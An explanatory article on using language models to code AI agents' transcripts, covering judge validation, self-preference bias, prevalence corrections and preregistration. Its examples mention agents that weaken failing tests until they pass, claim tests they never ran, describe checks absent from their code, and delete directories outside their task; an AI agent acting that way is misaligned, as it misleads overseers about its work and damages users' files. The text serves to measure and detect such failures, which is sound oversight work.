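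Some failures don't show in the agent's messages. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* analyses 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects and wrote reports. In one report, an agent described a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 assertions from another, but its code contained no such catalogue. An automatic grader still gave the run full marks.

The researchers therefore built a judge from Claude Opus 5 that could open the agent's files, search its logs and rerun parts of its code. They compared it with a single call to the same model that supplied only the transcript:

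| Agreement with human experts on 45 failure patterns, 50 runs | Transcript only | Judge that inspects files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the judge's labels that were right) | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall (share of the experts' labels that it found) | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The improvement is large, but file access may not explain all of it. The better judge also had a detailed rubric, up to 90 turns of work per run, and a program that rejected vague answers. The experts had refined the taxonomy on the same 50 runs, so both judges might do worse on new ones. The judge also had instructions to report 25 to 40 distinct issues in a typical run, and a quota like that can produce bad codes, as in the medical education study.

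The experts agreed less on codes about how well an agent monitors its own work, such as "lack of adversarial perspective", than on failures that leave concrete evidence. The paper treats these codes as lower-confidence throughout, but its main conclusion, that agents fail to check and revise their work, relies heavily on them.

The company can give its coder one list of the files that existed before each run and another of those that existed after. If `backups/` appears only in the first list, the coder doesn't have to infer the deletion from the agent's commands. No file would show whether the agent "failed to reflect" before deleting the directory.

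### Stable, unanimous and wrong

Running an LLM coder twice shows whether it is consistent. Liu and colleagues reran four of their models and got kappas of 0.871 to 0.995 between runs, although the models' overlap with people was low. Goodall and colleagues had four models repeat each judgement ten times. When more than 90% of the repeats gave the same answer, that answer was right 81% of the time. About 84% of the correct answers were "absent", so a coder that always answered "absent" would have done slightly better.

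Using several models doesn't solve the problem if they share a weakness. One of Haman's posts sarcastically praises a finding for surviving every analysis, as long as one particular participant stays in the data. Only 12 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm and the other 47 called it genuine praise, so a majority vote would have been wrong. In the teachers' study, people had chosen a code in 63% of the cases where all five models chose it, compared with 12% where only one model did. Unanimous labels are therefore safer, but people should still check a sample of them. They should also look for codes that every model leaves out, since 32% of the codes that people assigned were chosen by none of the models.

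A coder may also be more lenient toward agents built from its own model family. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, and that the size of this effect varies between datasets. In CooperBench, GPT-5 coded runs by GPT-5 and four other models. The AutoResearch judge was a Claude model, and Claude models produced a quarter of the runs. Both studies report agreement for all agents combined, which could hide a difference between families.

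A similar question applies to ContentBench, since seven of its ten best models came from Google or OpenAI, whose models had written the posts and helped to label them. But models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta also agreed with the labels at least 98.4% of the time, so a shared developer can't explain much of the high agreement.

The company can test for favouritism before it compares two agents. It takes 50 transcripts from each agent in which people have confirmed an unsupported test claim. Suppose the LLM coder catches 46 of the cases from the other family's agent but only 38 from the agent in its own family. The company then runs a coder from a third family on the same transcripts. If that coder catches about 45 from each agent, favouritism is a likely explanation. If it also catches only 38 from the agent in the first coder's family, those cases are probably harder to spot.

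### A test for replacing a coder

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a decision rule called the alternative annotator test in 2025. A model passes if it matches a group of human coders about as well as a member of that group does. The test requires at least three people who have coded the same material, so the company would have to train a third coder.

The test first leaves out one person, say R.K., and compares both R.K.'s label and the model's label with those of the other two people. Let *r* be the share of transcripts on which R.K. matches the others at least as well as the model does, and *m* the share on which the model matches them at least as well as R.K. does. Ties count towards both. The model wins against R.K. if the data show, with statistical confidence, that

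m > r − ε

where ε is an allowance for the time and money that a model saves. The authors suggest about 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. The procedure then leaves out each of the other people in turn, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 transcripts, R.K. matches the others better in 9 cases, the model does in 6, and they tie in 85. Then *r* is 0.94 and *m* is 0.91. The gap of 0.03 is far enough below an allowance of 0.15 that, with 100 transcripts, the model wins.

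The rule can pass a model that misses every instance of a rare failure. Suppose all three people mark a deletion in the same 6 of 100 transcripts, and a model answers "no" for all 100. The model loses in 6 cases and ties in 94, so the gap is only 0.06 and it passes without finding a single deletion. The company should test each code separately, on a sample in which the failure is common. If half the transcripts contained a deletion, the same model's gap would be 0.5.

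The test also treats the other people's labels as the standard. The models in the teachers' study would probably fail it because they overlapped with people much less than people did with one another, even though the blind expert had no overall preference. So if a model fails, the company should have someone judge a sample of the disputed labels blind before concluding that the mistakes are the model's.

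### Dividing the company's codes

These results suggest a different arrangement for each kind of code:

| Code | Who applies it | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported test claim | The LLM coder, using extracted edits, test results and messages | A random sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts |
| Deletion outside the task | A program and the LLM coder look for possible cases, and a person decides each one | All possible cases, plus planted deletions to test the search |
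| Cause of a failure | A person, who may use the LLM coder's quotations | Disputed cases, with a second person |
| Other | The LLM coder proposes cases, and a person reads them | Whether the codebook needs a new code |

The company can change this division of work as it gathers evidence. If people overturn almost none of the LLM coder's decisions about deletions in the next hundred possible cases, the company could let the model dismiss the obvious ones, such as an agent removing its own scratch file. A person should still read every case in which the deleted file might have belonged to the customer.

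## Can the counts be trusted when the coder makes mistakes?

Suppose the company adds a third code, "weakened test", for runs in which the agent edits a failing test until it passes. The agent does this in 100 of the 5,000 runs, a prevalence of 2%. The LLM coder catches 80% of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other transcripts unmarked (its specificity). Even with these rates, the coder's count is more than three times the true number.

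### How 2% becomes 6.5%

The coder flags 80 of the 100 true cases. It also flags 5% of the 4,900 clean transcripts, which adds 245 false alarms. That makes 325 flags, or 6.5% of the collection. In general,

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

which here is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065. Three of every four flags are false, because clean transcripts outnumber true cases 49 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces a lot of flags.

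The coder undercounts common failures instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the observed rate is too high below a certain prevalence and too low above it. For this coder, the two kinds of error cancel out at a prevalence of 20%. If it looked for unsupported test claims, which occur in 30% of runs, it would report 27.5%. This failure is 15 times as frequent as the rare one, but the company's chart would show it as only about four times as frequent.

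Now the company runs a new agent on the same bugs. The new agent also weakens tests in 2% of its runs, but its transcripts are shorter and tidier, and the coder's specificity on them is 98%. The observed rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.6%. The company would conclude that the new agent weakens tests just over half as often as the old one. With 5,000 runs of each agent, the gap is far too large to be sampling error, and more runs would only make the company more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

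The coder's overall accuracy is not enough to detect this problem, since it labels about 95% of the old agent's transcripts correctly and 98% of the new agent's. Epidemiologists have known about the problem since the 1950s. Their result is that the bias in a comparison depends on how the errors differ between the groups, not on overall accuracy, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies it to language models. The paper therefore defines validity for one stated comparison, with its outcome, prompts, population and sampling plan.

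### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old agent, this gives 0.015/0.75 = 2%, which is correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade answers.

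But the company doesn't know the coder's specificity. Suppose R.K. estimates it from 200 clean transcripts. The coder should raise about 10 false alarms, but could easily raise 7 or 13. With 13, the estimated specificity is 93.5% and the corrected rate is zero, while with 7 they are 96.5% and 3.9%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. Write *p* for the observed rate in *n* transcripts, θ for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of true cases and clean transcripts used to estimate them. Then

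variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

When a failure is rare, θ² is tiny and the specificity term dominates. With 200 clean transcripts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, as large as the failure rate itself. Reducing it to half a point would take more than 3,000 clean transcripts, and a company that had read that many would have little need for the correction.

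With 14 or more false alarms among the 200, the corrected rate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the researchers put its false alarm rate at 3.2% and applied the correction across 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%, and the researchers sensibly carried this uncertainty into their intervals. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of some kind of pair similar, most of those matches would be real at a 1% false alarm rate, but all of them could be false alarms at 9%.

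The correction also fails if the coder misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that carry out transactions in conversation, where the automatic judge caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one dataset it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a rate from zero flags. When such a judge reports a defect rate of 10%, the paper puts the true rate at roughly 29% to 56%. It offers this range only as an order of magnitude, because the judge's sensitivity is for defect patterns, while its flags are for single turns of conversation.

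### Reading the flags

The company can avoid much of this by reading all 325 flagged transcripts. R.K. and M.T. confirm 80 of them, then read a random 200 of the 4,675 unflagged transcripts. Each true case they find there stands for about 23. Since the coder missed 20 cases, they will probably find none, for an estimate of 1.6%, or one, for an estimate of 2.1%. If they find none, by the rule of three there could still be about 70 missed cases, so the rate could be as high as 3%.

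That is 525 transcripts of reading. The table shows how precise the estimate would be if the company spent the same effort in other ways. (Prediction-powered inference, in two of the rows, combines human and machine labels.)

| How the company uses 525 human labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Codes 525 random transcripts and applies Rogan–Gladen | 1.4 |
| Codes 525 random transcripts and applies prediction-powered inference | 1.0 |
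| Codes 525 random transcripts and ignores the LLM coder | 0.61 |
| Codes 525 random transcripts and applies tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.56 |
| Reads all 325 flags and 200 random unflagged transcripts | 0.43 |

For a failure this rare, the coder is much more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for counting failures. Estimating the count from its labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than not using the labels at all.

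Lee and colleagues work out when correcting machine labels gives a better estimate than using the same human labels directly. For a coder with equal sensitivity and specificity, their condition implies that correction can help only if both figures exceed about 85%. Even at 95%, it helps only for failures with a prevalence between about 6% and 94%. They also tested seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. None was accurate enough for correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

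For unsupported test claims, the company meets this condition. Its validation sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts gave a sensitivity of about 88% for the coder, and the same figures imply a specificity of 96% and a prevalence of 29%. At these rates, adding a very large number of machine labels makes each human label worth about two and a half human labels used alone.

### Combining human and machine labels

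Rogan–Gladen needs sensitivity and specificity as separate figures. Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, instead measures the machine's average error directly and adjusts for it:

estimate = machine rate in the full set + average of (human label − machine label) in a random sample

Suppose R.K. codes 200 random transcripts and finds 4 weakened tests, while the LLM coder flagged 13 in the same sample. The average difference is −9/200, or −4.5 points, which lowers the LLM coder's rate from 6.5% to 2.0%. A worse coder would produce a larger adjustment, so the estimate is right on average however bad the machine labels are.

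The estimate is right on average but imprecise. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 if R.K. simply divided 4 by 200. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and adds a tuning parameter, λ, that sets how much weight the machine labels get. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value in this example is about 0.24, which reduces the standard error to 0.9. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ.

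Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions. The company might use it to ask whether the new agent weakens tests more often once the difficulty of the bugs is taken into account. Each transcript gets an adjusted label. If nobody has read it, this is just the machine label. If somebody has, it is

adjusted label = machine label + (human label − machine label) / π

where π is the chance that the transcript had of being chosen for reading. If people read a random 5% and find a false flag, its adjusted label is 1 − 20, or −19. That is absurd as a label, but for every false flag that people find there are about 19 they haven't read, each still counting as 1, and the −19 cancels them. Reading all the flags and one in 23 of the other transcripts amounts to the same calculation, with π equal to 1 for flagged transcripts and about 0.04 for the rest.

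The method requires π to be known and above zero for every transcript, so R.K. can't add interesting transcripts to the sample afterwards. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on 18 classification tasks and found that the estimates had little bias and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method assumes that all the documents are available from the start, so R.K. can't use labels from the old agent's transcripts to correct the counts for a new agent.

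Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the coder's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation sample as in the full collection, so it still works when the sample contains far more failures than the collection does. Suppose R.K. validates the coder on a set in which half the transcripts contain a weakened test. Rogan–Gladen still gives 2%, but the plain prediction-powered formula gives 14%. In that set the coder misses more cases than it wrongly flags, so the formula raises the estimate when it should lower it. Rogan–Gladen's assumption can also fail, for example if R.K. filled the set with planted cases that are easier to spot than real ones. The measured sensitivity would then be too high and the corrected rate too low.

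All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no single right label, and propose reporting a range whose lower end counts every ambiguous text as "no" and whose upper end counts every one as "yes". If 1.5% of transcripts clearly contain a weakened test and another 1% could go either way, perhaps because the old test was itself wrong, the company would report 1.5% to 2.5%. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a rough sign of ambiguity, then correct it with a random sample that people have judged, so that people don't have to judge every transcript. When many texts are ambiguous, the range gets too wide to be useful, but in that case the codebook probably needs more work.

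### Errors that vary with who is speaking

The difference in specificity that gave the new agent its unearned advantage was invented, but real coders do make different errors for different groups. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found this in interviews with Rohingya refugees and local residents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews by hand, and Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao compared these labels with those from GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2.

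The models applied most codes too often, some more than others. Secular aspirations came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about 3 times as often in GPT-3.5's. For many of the 19 codes, the models' errors were related to traits of the person interviewed, such as refugee status, sex and education. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels showed such a link for only one code.

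Some of the conclusions changed as a result. In the sociologists' labels, refugees were significantly more likely than residents to express low educational ambitions. GPT-3.5's labels showed no such difference, but they suggested that parents had lower ambitions if the eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' labels gave no evidence of that.

These are very old models. The 2025 journal version by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao keeps the conclusion and lists Llama 3 among its keywords, but Llama 3 is old too. The text may also be part of the problem, because the models read machine translations into English, and the Rohingya interviews had already gone through Bengali. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but they could still be uneven across groups if one group's words are translated less accurately.

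AI agents differ in similar ways. One writes long explanations and another writes almost none, or their scaffolds record tool results in different formats. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether their answers were correct. Fiedler measured the judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

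| Biology | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judgements | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

Assuming the same error rates for both models made a wrong estimate much worse, because the correction divides the gap by a small number. If the company used the old agent's 95% specificity to correct both agents' counts, its false gap would also grow, though only from 2.9 points to 3.9. Separate human samples for each model give better estimates, but even the best method in the table overstated Gemma's lead threefold. On maths, the judge's error rates were more similar for the two models and the true difference was close to zero, but the shared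 correction still put Gemma almost 9 points behind.

So the company needs a validation sample from each agent and should report the coder's sensitivity and specificity separately for each one. It can also check whether false alarms depend on transcript length or bug type, much as Ashwin and colleagues did with interviewees' traits. If the coder is very poor on one agent, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the nicest result.

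### Wrong conclusions in almost a third of cases

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing statements on the economy than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the machine labels produced a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

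The best models had an average error rate of about 31% and the smallest about 50%, compared with about 53% for labels assigned at random. This average gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, regardless of how many of the 2,361 hypotheses are in each group. GPT-4o's 31% comes from finding a difference in 26% of the hypotheses that had none, and from missing 32% of the real differences and reversing another 4%.

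Some of these errors are less alarming because they involve borderline results. The standard was whether a test on the human labels reached significance, and changing a few labels can flip a result that only just reaches it. Error rates peaked near the threshold, at close to 70% for false positives, but they stayed substantial far from it, so borderline results don't explain all the errors.

The researchers could explain only 15% of the total variation, and whether a prompt included worked examples or gave detailed instructions accounted for under 1% of the explained part. No style of prompt was reliably safer across hypotheses, but the choice of model and prompt could matter a great deal for a single hypothesis. At least one of the tested combinations produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, and at least one reversed the direction for 68% of those with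 one. Someone who kept trying combinations could have got almost any result, which is why the researchers call the problem "LLM hacking", although most of their paper concerns honest mistakes.

High agreement between human coders didn't predict a lower risk either. This evidence is limited because the researchers had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. Most of the tasks with an agreement figure therefore showed perfect agreement, which left little variation to test as a predictor. Still, R.K. and M.T.'s kappa of 0.88 for unsupported test claims is no evidence that the LLM coder will do well on that code.

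Baumann and colleagues also tried 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%, while using 100 human labels alone gave a rate of about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, also lowered the false positive rate, but they missed real differences more often, at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixture.

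The company would face the same trade-off. Suppose the old agent weakens tests in 2% of runs and the new one in 4%, and people code 200 random transcripts from each. Even with tuned prediction-powered inference, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss this doubling roughly three times out of four. The uncorrected counts would make the difference look much more certain, but they could do the same for a difference that came only from the coder's mistakes. If missing a regression would be serious, the company should have people code more transcripts instead of dropping the correction.

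### Do newer models do better?

The 18 models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, all far less capable than today's models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 newer models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks with a known answer. In one, the models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer calories half the time. Each model worked under 11 setups that varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether it received items one at a time or in batches of ten.

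The results on the reviews are encouraging. The five newest models never labelled more than 2% of them as AI-written, although other models labelled at least 3% that way in 23 combinations of model and setup. One older result is a reason for caution about sending transcripts in batches to save money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11 to 13 per hundred when it read them ten at a time, a loss of more than ten points of specificity.

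The diary task is harder to interpret. Thomas and colleagues counted a combination as "hacked" if the later day won at least 53% of the time, and 44 combinations met that threshold. But with 100 pairs, chance alone would reach 53% almost a third of the time. Only two combinations, both using Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59%, which the researchers equate with conventional statistical significance.

Newer models seem harder to push towards a chosen answer, at least on these tasks. But neither task resembles the 2,361 hypotheses, and *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can lead to different scientific conclusions. The best next step would be to retest those hypotheses with current models.

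### What to fix before the full run

Statistical corrections don't stop anyone from trying ten prompts and reporting the one with the nicest result. Nobody at the company has to be dishonest for this to happen. If the first count shows that an expensive new agent is no better than the old one, people will look for faults in the prompt, and they would not have looked if the count had come out the other way. The company should therefore write down its choices before the LLM coder sees the full set:

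| Choice | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Codebook | Version 4, with the rules for ambiguous cases |
| Model | Exact version and settings, and one transcript per request |
| Prompt | Full text, and what happens to unusable answers: one retry, then a person codes the transcript |
| Comparisons | Weakened tests and unsupported test claims, old agent against new, on the same bugs |
| Validation sample | How many transcripts people will read from each agent, each transcript's chance of selection, and the formula for the corrected rate |

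Thomas and colleagues drop an answer that is still unusable after a retry, but the company should treat it like a refusal and have a person code the transcript. The company can explore other comparisons later if it reports them as exploration. Baumann and colleagues also recommend publishing every combination of model and prompt that a team tried, including those it rejected.

A written plan protects less here than in a clinical trial, where the data don't exist when the plan is written. R.K. could run the coder on all 5,000 transcripts before registering the plan. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the procedure and then using the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody can have tried in advance. Among the models they followed, the average wait would have been about two weeks. In their tests, around 73% of the setups that had given a false result did not give one with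 the next model. On the diaries, luck alone would produce a figure of about 69%, so the reviews, where this happened in 17 of 23 setups, are better evidence.

Because the company can produce new data whenever it likes, it can also tune the prompt on the existing transcripts, fix everything in the table, and then run both agents on bugs that neither has seen. If someone finds a real mistake in the prompt halfway through, the company should correct it, recode every transcript from both agents, and publish the old counts next to the new ones.
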